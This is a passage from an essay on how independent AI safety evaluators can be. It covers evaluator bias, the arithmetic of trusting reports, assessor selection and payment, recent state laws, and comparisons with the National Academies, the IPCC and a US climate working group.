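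The critics' case seems stronger. The groups' raw averages barely differed, and the gap became large only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines. Only nine teams opposed immigration. Borjas and Breznau call the evidence exploratory and point out that the researchers' views were not randomly assigned. This evidence therefore leaves open whether conviction alone biases an analysis.

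The evidence that experts' findings can depend on which side they work for or who pays them is firmer, because Murrie's team and Duflo's both used random assignment. None of these studies tested AI evaluators. In AI, the direction of the bias is easier to predict than its size. The effect could be large because so much depends on the evaluator's judgement, and Murrie's team found the wider gap on the instrument that required more judgement. It could also be smaller, because computers score many AI tests and a permanent civil servant doesn't need to win the next contract.

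### How far a finding should change a reader's mind

A reader deciding only how much to trust a report needs to know how often the body would report the same thing if the truth were different. The reader doesn't need to settle whether money, loyalty or conviction influenced the report.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, so a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before evaluation. An independent body rates 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones as safe. A tied body, whose director wants models released, rates 99% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones as safe. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

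| Out of 1,000 models | Independent body | Tied body |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models it calls safe | 760 | 792 |
| Dangerous models it calls safe | 20 | 140 |
| **Chance of danger after "safe"** | **2.6%** | **15%** |
| Safe models it calls dangerous | 40 | 8 |
| Dangerous models it calls dangerous | 180 | 60 |
| **Chance of danger after "dangerous"** | **82%** | **88%** |

A "safe" report from the independent body cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 2.6%, while one from the tied body cuts it only to 15%. The same result follows from the odds, which are 4 to 1 that a model is safe before any report. The independent body is 9.5 times as likely to say "safe" about a safe model as about a dangerous one (95% divided by 10%), so its report raises the odds to 38 to 1. The tied body is only 1.4 times as likely to do so, and its report raises the odds to about 5.7 to 1. Statisticians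 call this multiplier the likelihood ratio, and it is a good measure of a finding's credibility.

A report of danger is more credible from the tied body than from the independent one. The tied body would rather not call any model dangerous, so it has probably seen strong evidence when it does, and it calls only 8 of 800 safe models dangerous. This is why people give extra weight to findings that go against the evaluator's interest. But the tied body gives far fewer useful warnings, identifying 60 of the 200 dangerous models while the independent body identifies 180.

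The extra weight depends on the body being reluctant to raise false alarms. If the tied body were also careless and called 5% of safe models dangerous, its warning would leave the chance that a model is dangerous at 60%. Outsiders also have to identify the body's interest correctly. A government centre that criticises a rival country's model isn't reporting against its government's interest, and a company may be glad to tell investors that its new model is powerful enough to be dangerous.

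The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator whose funder campaigns for a pause. Suppose it calls 99% of dangerous models dangerous, but also 70% of safe ones. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the evaluation, a warning raises that chance only to 26%, while a finding that the model is safe lowers it to below 1%.

Suspicion alone also reduces an honest body's credibility. If outsiders think an evaluator is equally likely to be the independent body or the tied one, they should assume about a 9% chance of danger when it reports "safe", even if it is in fact independent. The public is then less reassured than the tests justify. This supports the National Research Council's old warning that the mere perception of influence can damage an assessment.

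Outsiders can't easily estimate these rates from a body's verdicts. The independent body would call 78% of models safe and the tied body 93%, so an outsider would need dozens of verdicts to tell the two bodies apart, and would also have to know how many models were dangerous. It would be quicker to have someone else re-test a random sample, as Duflo and colleagues did with the pollution readings.

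### Truthful reports of a convenient test

Even a body that publishes every result truthfully can mislead if its sponsor designs the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much a sponsor can influence a decision this way. Their example involves a prosecutor and a judge, but it applies equally well to an AI company and a regulator.

Suppose only 30 of every 100 models are safe, and the regulator approves a model if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test she approves none, and with a perfect test she would approve the 30 safe ones. The company designs a test that all 30 safe models pass, along with 30 of the 70 dangerous ones. It might do this by giving the testers only enough time to break the weakest safeguards. It then reports every result, and the regulator knows exactly how the test works. Half of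 the 60 models that pass are safe, so she thinks each of them is 50% likely to be safe and approves them all.

The company has doubled its approvals without lying. No other test could get it more, because if the regulator approved more than 60 models, fewer than half would be safe. The regulator is no better off, since she wrongly approves 30 dangerous models with the test and would have wrongly rejected 30 safe ones without it. A campaign group could use the same method in reverse, by designing a test that fails every dangerous model and as many safe ones as it can while the regulator is still willing to reject the models that fail.

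Real companies can't tune a test this precisely, and few regulators have one clear threshold. But a regulator who suspects that a test was designed to suit the company can protect herself by raising her threshold. If she approves only models that are at least 90% likely to be safe, the company can let through only about three dangerous models along with the 30 safe ones, so it has to design a much better test. She must then be willing to reject a model she thinks is 80% likely to be safe, which may be hard to defend when the government wants to win an AI race.

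### When silence is bad news

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the regulator sees every result. If a body can withhold results, outsiders have to interpret its silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that outsiders can learn as much from silence as from a report.

Five hypothetical companies have each tested their own model on a dangerous task, and the models succeed 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. The companies can withhold their results but can't lie about them. If all five withhold them, outsiders will assume the average, 30%, for each. That makes the two safest models look more dangerous than they are, so their makers publish. Outsiders then expect 40% from the remaining three, and the company at 30% publishes too. The expectation for the last two rises to 45%, which gives the company at 40% a reason to publish. That leaves only the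 50% result unpublished, and outsiders can work it out.

The argument holds only if outsiders know that the test took place, can verify a published result, and know which result the body would like to announce, and if publishing is easy and inexpensive. Under these conditions, silence from a body that wants a model released is evidence that the model is unsafe. A body that wants the model banned would have published an alarming result, so its silence is evidence that the model is safe.

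Secrecy makes silence weaker evidence of danger, because it gives a body a reason to withhold good results too. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 models are dangerous. Suppose the body classifies every model correctly but withholds every dangerous result. If it is free to publish the rest, its silence about a model means that the model is dangerous. If security rules block half of all results, good or bad, the body stays silent about 200 dangerous models and 400 safe ones, so the chance that a model is dangerous rises only from 20% to 33% when the body is silent about it. If the rules block 90% of results, the chance rises only to 22%.

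When a body stops publishing altogether, as CAISI has, outsiders can't infer that any particular model did badly. They have more reason to worry if a body publishes most of its results but withholds its results for one model. A body with something to hide will therefore prefer the broadest secrecy rule it can get.

Evaluators could help outsiders draw conclusions from their findings by announcing each test before it starts and promising a one-line result by a set date. If no result appears by then, outsiders at least know which test to ask about.

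## The kinds of independence and the rules that define them

An evaluator that announces a test in advance may still be unable to finish it or publish the results. The developer can withdraw the model, the funder can stop paying, and a minister can forbid publication. Independence from one of them doesn't protect the evaluator from the others, so it is more useful to ask what kind of independence a body has, and from whom, than whether it is independent.

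### Five kinds of independence

| Kind | A body has it if no party with a stake in the finding can... |
|---|---|
| Financial | reward or punish it with money |
| Organisational | appoint, dismiss or give orders to its staff |
| Editorial | change, delay or block its report |
| Informational | decide which evidence it sees |
| Intellectual | settle which questions it asks and which assumptions it starts from |

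A body can have some kinds of independence and lack others. A university laboratory might test a model using a public grant and its own staff, but get access to the model only by agreeing to let the developer delete passages from the paper. The laboratory would have financial and organisational independence but no editorial independence.

A body with all five kinds of independence may still not be impartial. A retired engineer who pays for his own tests and answers to nobody may have decided years ago that AI is harmless, or that it will kill everyone, and ignore any result that contradicts this belief. An auditor who isn't financially independent may still be impartial and report that a client's model failed, even though the client could dismiss her. One good reason for rules to focus on independence is that outsiders can find out who pays an auditor more easily than whether she would risk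 her job to report a failure.

Competence is also separate from independence. An inspectorate with a legal right to see every file has informational independence, but it can make little use of the files if none of its staff understand them. A team of experts has the competence but lacks informational independence if the developer gives it only two days and a public chat window.

A body can also have editorial independence without transparency, if its director is free to publish any of its findings but chooses not to. Conversely, an evaluation firm can lack editorial independence but be transparent about it. If the firm publishes its whole contract, including a clause that lets the developer edit the report, readers at least know to be careful.

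Intellectual independence is the hardest kind to check. An evaluator who learned the work at an AI company may be willing to report any result, yet test only for the dangers the company taught her to look for. Nobody has to tell her to limit her tests this way, and she may not notice that she is doing it.

### Independence from developers and from governments

CAISI depends on different parties for different things. The Commerce Secretary sets its mandate, and it relies on AI companies for access, although they can't dismiss its staff. A developer can dismiss an evaluation firm it hires, but a minister can't. The non-profit METR works for neither a government nor a developer, but it still needs a developer's permission for access.

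A body's dependence therefore matters more for some findings than for others. A developer's contractor is an unreliable source on whether that developer's model is safe, but could be a good source on whether a government has understated the risks of a rival's model. A government centre might judge fairly between two domestic companies and still be unreliable on whether domestic models need regulation.

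An evaluator can also depend on other evaluators. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* by asking who controls the infrastructure a test needs, such as computing power, model access, data and funding. They call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies that infrastructure. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue the work over time.

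Their framework, PAAI, has four parts:

- Power covers who designs the evaluation and who controls its infrastructure.
- Access covers the terms on which evaluators can use that infrastructure, including how long they can keep it.
- Adequacy covers whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the system.
- Independence covers whether the evaluators can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and carry on without anyone else's approval.

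Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. In four of them, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or part of the design, and the African participants had little or no independence where the researchers could assess it. In five, African teams led the design but lacked their own infrastructure. Three of these teams tested models and were only partially independent, while the other two wrote critiques or reviews without running any models.

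African teams had more control in the remaining three projects. One project relied on free computing credits from Microsoft and had partial independence. In the other two, the teams controlled both the design and the infrastructure and had high independence, each without a large budget. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips for a study of speech recognition, and a South African team used university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers.

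The researchers found a similar division of labour in three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes, where the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no public record of it running a model. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which Kenya contributed. The people best placed to notice the errors therefore had the least control over the scoring. There is no record of Canada running a model in any of the three tests either, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation.

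This evidence is limited because Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, which can't show whether Kenya or Canada chose its role. They also acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run a test as part of independence.

The framework is also better at detecting dependence on a technology company than on a funder or government with a fixed policy. It counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the project. But a team that hopes for another grant has a reason to please the funder, and a foundation that campaigns for a pause could pay for the whole project without lowering the score. In the joint tests, the researchers examined each institute's role relative to the other institutes, but not its independence from its own government.

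### Who pays and who chooses

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when an organization chooses who assesses it. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the securities the banks sold. A bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies therefore had a reason to be lenient, and investors bought top-rated securities backed by risky mortgages. The government had officially designated the agencies, but banks still chose and paid them.

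Shopping around for ratings can distort them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each mistakenly give the top rating to 20% of bad securities, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all three spot a bad security is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A bank that asks all three and uses only the best rating gets the top rating for about 49% of its bad securities. If somebody else picks one agency at random, the figure falls to 20%. An AI developer who can commission several evaluations and publish only one has the same advantage as the bank, and so does a campaign group that publishes only the most alarming of several reports.

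Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make AI companies pay into a common fund, with fees on a sliding scale. A separate administrator would choose an independent verification organisation (IVO) for each assessment and pay it from the fund, so companies would no longer choose who assesses them.

IVOs would compete for the work by submitting evaluation plans. The administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough, and could rotate the work among IVOs if several qualified. A company could object to its evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The IVO would earn its fee by completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. It couldn't earn more by finding more failures, because that would bias it toward finding them. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies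 nor the original evaluator could veto.

The Gujarat experiment supports this design. Pollution auditors there became more truthful under a package of changes that included random assignment and central payment. Making the payments compulsory also matters. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back but can decline to add more, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta for additional money.

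Sponsors with different interests can also share the cost. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. It has separate research and review committees. According to Kalkar and colleagues, these committees evaluate projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. A regulator and the industry it regulates often want different answers, so each has a reason to object if a study favours the other.

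This balance might not carry over to AI. A government that wants to win an AI race and a company that wants to release a model would both welcome a finding that the model is safe. Joint funding from them would give the evaluator more money, but neither sponsor would want it to find dangers. Adding insurers as funders might help, since they would have to pay for harm from any danger the evaluator missed.

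A compulsory fund has a related weakness, because it makes the evaluator depend less on the company but more on whoever controls the fund. Kalkar and colleagues want a committee with fixed terms to oversee the assignments, and a publicly accountable body to approve the budget. They say the committee should be "independently selected", but not who should select it. If a minister with a fixed policy makes the appointments, evaluators will no longer depend on the developers, but they will have a new reason to worry about displeasing the minister.

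### Dividing the work between several bodies

The fund is one part of a larger design. Kalkar and colleagues divide the work of evaluation according to four principles:

1. An IVO's findings are evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about them.
2. Those who set the rules do not apply them.
3. Those who apply the rules do not police themselves.
4. Those who pay for evaluations do not control them.

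The first principle resembles the Red Book's distinction between risk assessment and risk management. Under the second, legislators would decide which systems need an evaluation and standards bodies would decide what it should measure, but neither would carry it out. Under the third, an oversight body would license IVOs and review samples of their work without evaluating AI systems itself. The common fund serves the fourth principle.

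The plan that an IVO records before testing would also be its bid and the basis for its payment. The oversight body would check that the plan's requests for information were proportionate. Before testing began, the IVO would therefore know what it had to do to be paid, and the company would know what information it had to hand over.

For this to work, auditors must be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a result. Evidence can be insufficient even when no company is hiding anything. In a case that Kalkar and colleagues cite, Michigan's unemployment agency failed to give state auditors credible, complete and timely data about an automated system. The agency relied on the system's outside developer for the data. An auditor who had to choose between "pass" and "fail" would have been guessing. An auditor who can report "insufficient evidence" can identify the gap, and a buyer can refuse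 to use the system until someone fills it.

The four principles work less well against a government that has already chosen its policy. Separate bodies can check each other only if different people control them. If one minister appoints the standards body, the oversight body and the fund's administrator, the arrangement formally satisfies all four principles, but all three appointees still answer to the same person. Kalkar and colleagues partly recognise this danger. They say it may be wise to insulate the oversight body from political shifts, and that it need not be part of the government.

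The paper also acknowledges that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and leaves the problem to further research. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer can sell them, or declare them and withdraw from the assessment, but she can't get rid of her opinions as easily. The paper's standard is that evaluators may hold views about AI as long as those views do not determine the finding in advance. This is sensible but hard to check in any single case.

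Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' competence by including simulated cases in their ordinary work without telling them which ones are simulated. An overseer could adapt this to measure political bias by giving several teams the same test results and telling half of them that the model is American and the other half that it is Chinese. If the two groups reached different verdicts, the supposed nationality would be the likely reason. This would require enough teams to rule out chance, and evaluators might recognise a famous model from its answers, but the results would be better evidence than a signed statement of neutrality.

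The paper's four authors have a stake in the subject. All belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also belong to Humane Intelligence and the other two to Civitaas Insights. They argue that IVOs should serve the many companies that use AI as well as the few that build it, and that companies should have to pay, which would greatly enlarge the market for evaluation. They also refer readers to a testing forum that two of them organise, which they disclose in a footnote. Their stake doesn't make their proposals wrong, and some would cost evaluators money, such as the rule against selling advice to the companies they assess. But their case for separating payment from control deserves more trust than their view of how much evaluation is needed.

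### What the laws require

Several American states have begun to write rules of this kind. The table draws on the comparison by Kalkar and colleagues and, for California, on the laws themselves.

| Law or proposal | Status | Must developers undergo an assessment? | Who approves the evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |
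| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yes, large developers every year from 2028 | Not specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | No, a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | No | Attorney General |
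| Great American AI Act | Federal draft | Audits of frontier models twice a year | CAISI, now CAISSI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | Yes, very large developers twice a year | Commerce Department |

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating IVOs by January 2028. The agency must consider whether an IVO's operations or management depend in any way on the company it assesses, and whether the IVO reaches its conclusions free from that company's control. The company may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the full text.

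These criteria cover organisational independence and part of financial and editorial independence. But the company can choose which IVO to hire, as the banks did with rating agencies, and the law gives the IVO no right to see evidence. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, but an audit that follows a standard identified under the law can count as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm, so companies have some reason to want a favourable audit.

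The law's origins raise a smaller question of independence. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names an organisation called Fathom as the bill's source. Kalkar and colleagues quote a figure from Fathom's own survey, that 67% of Americans have a positive impression of IVOs.

AB 1405 is more detailed and applies to audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although an ordinary fee doesn't count as one. They also may not audit a subject they were significantly responsible for at the same company in the previous 12 months. The law explicitly requires competence and impartial judgement as well.

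On informational independence, AB 1405 requires auditors to report any material gaps in their evidence or access, but doesn't entitle them to the missing evidence or access. The report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Lawmakers also weakened a rule that, in earlier versions, barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

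The other states emphasise different kinds of independence. Illinois requires auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This may still allow ordinary fees, since otherwise somebody other than the developers would have to pay for the audits. Ohio's bill would require independence from the AI industry, which is broader than independence from one client. It would also let each IVO choose which risks to assess, whereas in Connecticut the state sets the standards. Ohio's approach would give evaluators more intellectual independence, but a tied body could use that freedom to choose only the risks that suit its funder.

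Neither California law has a clause about a government that has already settled on a policy, and Kalkar and colleagues list no such safeguard in the other laws and proposals. SB 813 defines independence only in relation to the company under assessment. AB 1405 is slightly broader and forbids any financial, business, employment "or other interest or relationship" that would impair an auditor's objectivity. A court might apply those words to an auditor who relies on a ministry or a campaign group for most of its income. They wouldn't apply to a government centre that tests models for itself, since the law covers only those who audit on behalf of someone else.

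The ordinary procedures in these laws may be their best protection against political pressure. California must publish its criteria for IVOs, and under AB 1405 it must give an auditor written reasons and a chance to respond before removing the auditor from the register. An official who wanted to punish an auditor for an unwelcome finding would at least have to give another reason in writing.

The federal proposals would make such protection more important. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license the IVOs that assess frontier models. The FRONTIER AI Act would give licensing to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and give CAISI the task of developing the evaluation standards. CAISI also tests models itself and has a mandate to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. This arrangement fits badly with the principle that those who set or police the rules should not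 also apply them.

A licensing body can influence results without altering any finding, by preferring evaluators whose methods seldom produce warnings. A government committed to a pause could instead prefer evaluators whose methods usually produce them. In either case, every IVO could truthfully say it was independent of the developers. Neither proposal was close to becoming law in early September 2026, when MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled.

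### Whether strict rules leave enough evaluators

Strict independence rules could exclude many of the few people who can do the work. Suppose a country has 100 people who can test a model's ability to break into computer networks. Sixty have worked for an AI company, including five who worked on the model in question within the past year. A rule like California's would exclude those five. A ban on anyone who has ever worked in the industry would leave only 40, and might exclude the people who best understand how such models fail.

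The strictest standards could also exclude evaluators who have few resources. Adan and colleagues compared their cases with AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation that covers access, resources, and freedom over methods and reporting. They could compare eight projects that had an African evaluator, and none documented meeting all the conditions. They doubt that many academic evaluations anywhere would. Most organisations that write such standards already have the infrastructure to meet them. A government that accepted only evaluations meeting every condition might end up relying on a few well-funded bodies in rich countries.

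The pool can be enlarged without giving up independence. Kalkar and colleagues propose spending part of the common fund on training and new entrants, licensing IVOs for particular kinds of work, and letting small specialists join a team under one accountable leader. They would phase in the stricter requirements as methods and qualifications develop. They would also bar people from assessing a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares, a much narrower rule than banning anyone who has worked in the industry. These changes would take years, but Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

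The objection about access is stronger while access remains voluntary. A developer may reasonably refuse to show its secrets to strangers, and has less to fear from evaluators it knows and can hold to a contract. Kalkar and colleagues would protect these secrets with security checks, confidentiality agreements and controlled environments that restrict copying. An evaluator that mishandled them could lose its licence and face legal penalties. These measures wouldn't persuade a developer that mainly fears a bad result, so the law would also have to require access.

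If a shortage of experts forces a government to compromise on independence, it should relax the rules about evaluators' past jobs before the rules about who can choose, pay or silence them. A former employee may still feel loyal to the developer, but colleagues without that history can check her work, and readers can take it into account if she discloses it. These safeguards don't help readers if the developer can stop her from publishing her report. Better rules can also improve the work of the experts a country already has, as they did with Gujarat's auditors.

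## How independent scientific review works and how it compares

Scientists in other fields have dealt for much longer than AI evaluators with sponsors who want to choose or silence their assessors. Their usual answer is independent scientific review, in which experts assess the evidence and no party with a stake in the finding controls who the experts are, what they read, who checks their work or whether they publish it. Two well-known reviewers, neither of which fits this definition completely, are the US National Academies, a private institution that advises the American government on science, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that reviews climate research.

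### How the National Academies protect a finding

According to EPA (2016), a study by the academies has four stages: defining the study, choosing the committee, gathering evidence and drafting, and reviewing the report.

The academies' staff first agree on the questions with the sponsor, usually a federal agency. The National Academy of Engineering's *Attention NAE Members* explains that reviewers check that the report stays within these questions, so the sponsor probably has more influence at this stage than at any later one. An agency that would rather not hear about a danger can leave it out of the questions, but these are public, so outsiders may notice the omission.

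The academies then appoint the committee themselves. According to a form the National Academies once gave to candidates, the section on their work in the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on outside advice to the government, requires them to publish the names and short biographies of the people they intend to appoint.

Candidates also disclose their interests. Under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, COI, and Independence*, people have a conflict if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a partner or dependent child. The academies may still appoint someone with an unavoidable conflict, but they must disclose the conflict on their website and in the report. In a study of a chemical, a toxicologist who owned shares in its manufacturer would have a conflict, but one who had only long argued that the chemical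 was harmless would not. Because firm opinions don't count as conflicts, the academies try to balance them rather than exclude them.

While the committee works, the public can see the written material that others present to it. Outside experts who are anonymous to the committee then review the draft. The committee must answer their comments but doesn't have to agree with them, and separate monitors check the answers. This prevents a reviewer with a grudge from dictating the text and the committee from ignoring a good objection. A committee member who still disagrees with the others can add a written dissent.

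The sponsor may not see the report until it has passed this review, according to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*. The academies then send it to the sponsor and publish it. An unhappy sponsor can ignore the report or spend its money elsewhere next time, but can't edit or suppress it. Under these rules, the imaginary testing centre would have had to show its full report, including page 40, to biologists the minister had not chosen.

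The rules don't always work. POGO (2021), a US government watchdog, complained about a 14-member committee on which two members had disclosed conflicts and seven more had ties that the academies did not disclose. It also pointed to a 2011 report that argued for wider access to pain relief while opioid abuse was rising. Nine of the 19 panel members had financial ties to the industry within three years of working on that report, and the academies had accepted millions of dollars from drug companies. The definition of a conflict may be part of the problem, since a report will not "directly and predictably" affect a consulting fee from a few years ago. In 2017, the academies began to print conflicts in the reports themselves instead of only online (The Scientist, *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*). This helps readers only with conflicts that the academies recognise.

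### How governments approve IPCC summaries

Governments have a much larger role at the IPCC. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they help decide which questions the IPCC examines, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports.

A full IPCC report can run to thousands of pages, and few ministers read more than its Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates go through the summary line by line and must all agree on each sentence. The scientists who wrote the report attend and can refuse wording that contradicts it. A delegation can therefore weaken or delete a true sentence, but would find it very hard to insert a false one.

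Delegates can still damage a summary by deleting text. In 2014 they cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation because they could agree on nothing longer. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on that subject, complained in an open letter. The chapter itself was left intact, so anyone who read it could find what delegates had cut from the summary. The British public could not check the 2002 dossier on Iraq this way, because the assessments behind it were secret.

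Line-by-line approval has two advantages that partly make up for the damage. A government that has approved every sentence can't easily dismiss the summary later. The governments also want different things, so an oil exporter and a low-lying island state will rarely object to the same sentence. A single minister approving a summary line by line would face no such opposition.

The IPCC describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning it reports what would follow from a choice and leaves the choice to others. For example, its 2018 report *Global Warming of 1.5°C* found that keeping warming to that level, with little or no overshoot, would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall about 45% between 2010 and 2030, but it did not say that governments should aim for 1.5°C. Many campaigners treated the figure as an instruction, but a government that thought the cost too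 high could have accepted the finding and rejected the target. An AI reviewer could similarly report that a model gives novices real help unless the developer blocks certain answers, without telling anyone to block them or to ban the model.

This rule doesn't make the choice of questions neutral, and neither does the Red Book's distinction between risk assessment and risk management. Governments asked for the 1.5°C report, and a review of the consequences of 1.5°C of warming draws attention to that target whatever its findings.

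### Two reports on greenhouse gases

In the summer of 2025, two groups of American scientists reported seven weeks apart on nearly the same question, whether greenhouse gases endanger people's health and welfare. One group worked for a government that had already announced its policy, and the other worked under the academies' rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found in 2009 that the gases do endanger people, and this "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for regulating them under the Clean Air Act, so the policy depended on a finding, as it had with benzene. The Trump administration wanted to end the regulation, and in July 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw the finding, citing a new report by the Energy Department's Climate Working Group.

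| | Climate Working Group | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Energy Secretary Chris Wright | The academies |
| Time | About four months | About six weeks |
| Review before publication | Energy Department staff | Outside experts |
| Scope | Climate science and its uncertainties, plus the likely effect of American climate policy | Evidence since 2009 of harm to health and welfare in the United States |
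| Conclusion | Warming appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe | The 2009 finding was accurate, and the evidence for it is now stronger |

The selection of members seems to explain much of the difference. Wright hand-picked the working group's five members shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were preparing the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). In its complaint against the department, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) alleged that he chose all five for their scepticism and that none of them shared the view of most climate scientists. The Fund opposes the administration, but the department later did not deny that the panel lacked balance. Speed doesn't explain the difference, since the independent review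 was quicker, drawing on decades of earlier assessments and the academies' existing staff and procedures.

*Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal* describes a review of the report, over 400 pages long, that more than 85 scientists outside the government organised and wrote. They accused the working group of selecting convenient studies and misrepresenting others, and judged the report unfit to inform policy. Most of them already held the mainstream view, so their general verdict is not very informative. Their specific objections deserve more weight, because a reader can look up a cited study and check whether the working group described it correctly.

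The working group replied that Wright had kept his promise not to interfere with its text, and that it had meant to draw attention to evidence that mainstream assessments neglect rather than to review everything. There is no strong reason to doubt that he kept the promise, but this offers little reassurance. Wright had picked five people whose published views he already knew, so he had no need to edit what they wrote. The working group had editorial independence, but the choice of its members had already introduced the bias.

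The second point is better. Critics of a consensus sometimes find real errors, and a government may reasonably pay them to look. But the EPA needed to know what the evidence shows as a whole, and a group that looks for neglected evidence on one side can't also provide that.

The academies were open to a similar charge. They began their study on their own initiative soon after the EPA announced its proposal, and they had endorsed the mainstream view of climate change for years. Republicans in Congress accused them of having decided in advance. Their conclusion was predictable, but strong evidence also makes a conclusion predictable. The academies earn much of their income from federal agencies, so contradicting the government went against their financial interest. They paid for the study from their own funds, asked the public for evidence and submitted the draft to outside reviewers. These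 steps don't prove the academies right, but they provided more chances to catch errors than the working group's procedure did.

### What the Advisory Committee Act tests

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued the Energy Department in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The act applies when a federal agency sets up an advisory group that includes outsiders. S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025) notes that the act requires such committees to have balanced viewpoints and hold public meetings. The act also requires safeguards to keep the appointing agency and special interests from inappropriately influencing a committee's advice.

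The department disbanded the working group during the lawsuit. The plaintiffs argued that the case should continue, telling the court that "the rule of law is not a game of catch me if you can", as Axios' *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science* (2025) reports. The department told Axios it would keep arguing for a "more science-based and less ideological conversation" about the climate.

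The government's main legal defence was an exemption for groups that an agency assembles only to exchange facts or information. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reports that Judge William Young rejected this defence on 17 September. By coincidence, the academies published their report the same day. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that the government later stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the advisory law's transparency rules, and that Young ordered it to hand over the group's records within two weeks.

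On 30 January 2026 the judge declared that the department had violated the act. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* quotes his finding that the group had given "substantive policy" advice. According to the journalist Lisa Friedman, he noted that the department did not dispute that it had failed to hold open meetings or assemble a balance of viewpoints.

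The ruling is about procedure, including balanced membership and public meetings. It does not establish whether the five hand-picked sceptics were right about the climate. Because the department did not defend the group's membership, the court also did not have to decide how much balance the act requires. That would be hard to decide, because if 97 of every 100 specialists agree, a committee of five with one dissenter over-represents the dissent, while a committee with none leaves it out.

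The EPA still repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026. The working group's report had helped launch the proposal, but the EPA based the final repeal on a legal argument about the limits of its powers under the Clean Air Act rather than on the group's science. The lawsuit, the scientists' critique and the academies' study may have made the report a liability, or the agency may simply have thought the legal argument was stronger.

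An American agency that hand-picked a panel of outside experts to play down or exaggerate the risks of AI could face the same kind of lawsuit. But the act doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, so the testers at CAISI could work in secret and all share one opinion without breaking it.

### The International AI Safety Report

AI has had an international scientific review since 2024. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to a UK government notice titled *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition.

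The International AI Safety Report has a mandate to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and governments can reduce those risks. It does not recommend policies. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and his writers decide on the content. An advisory panel, with members nominated by about 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN, comments on their drafts. Unlike IPCC delegates, the panel's members don't approve the summary line by line, so governments can't delete sentences they dislike.

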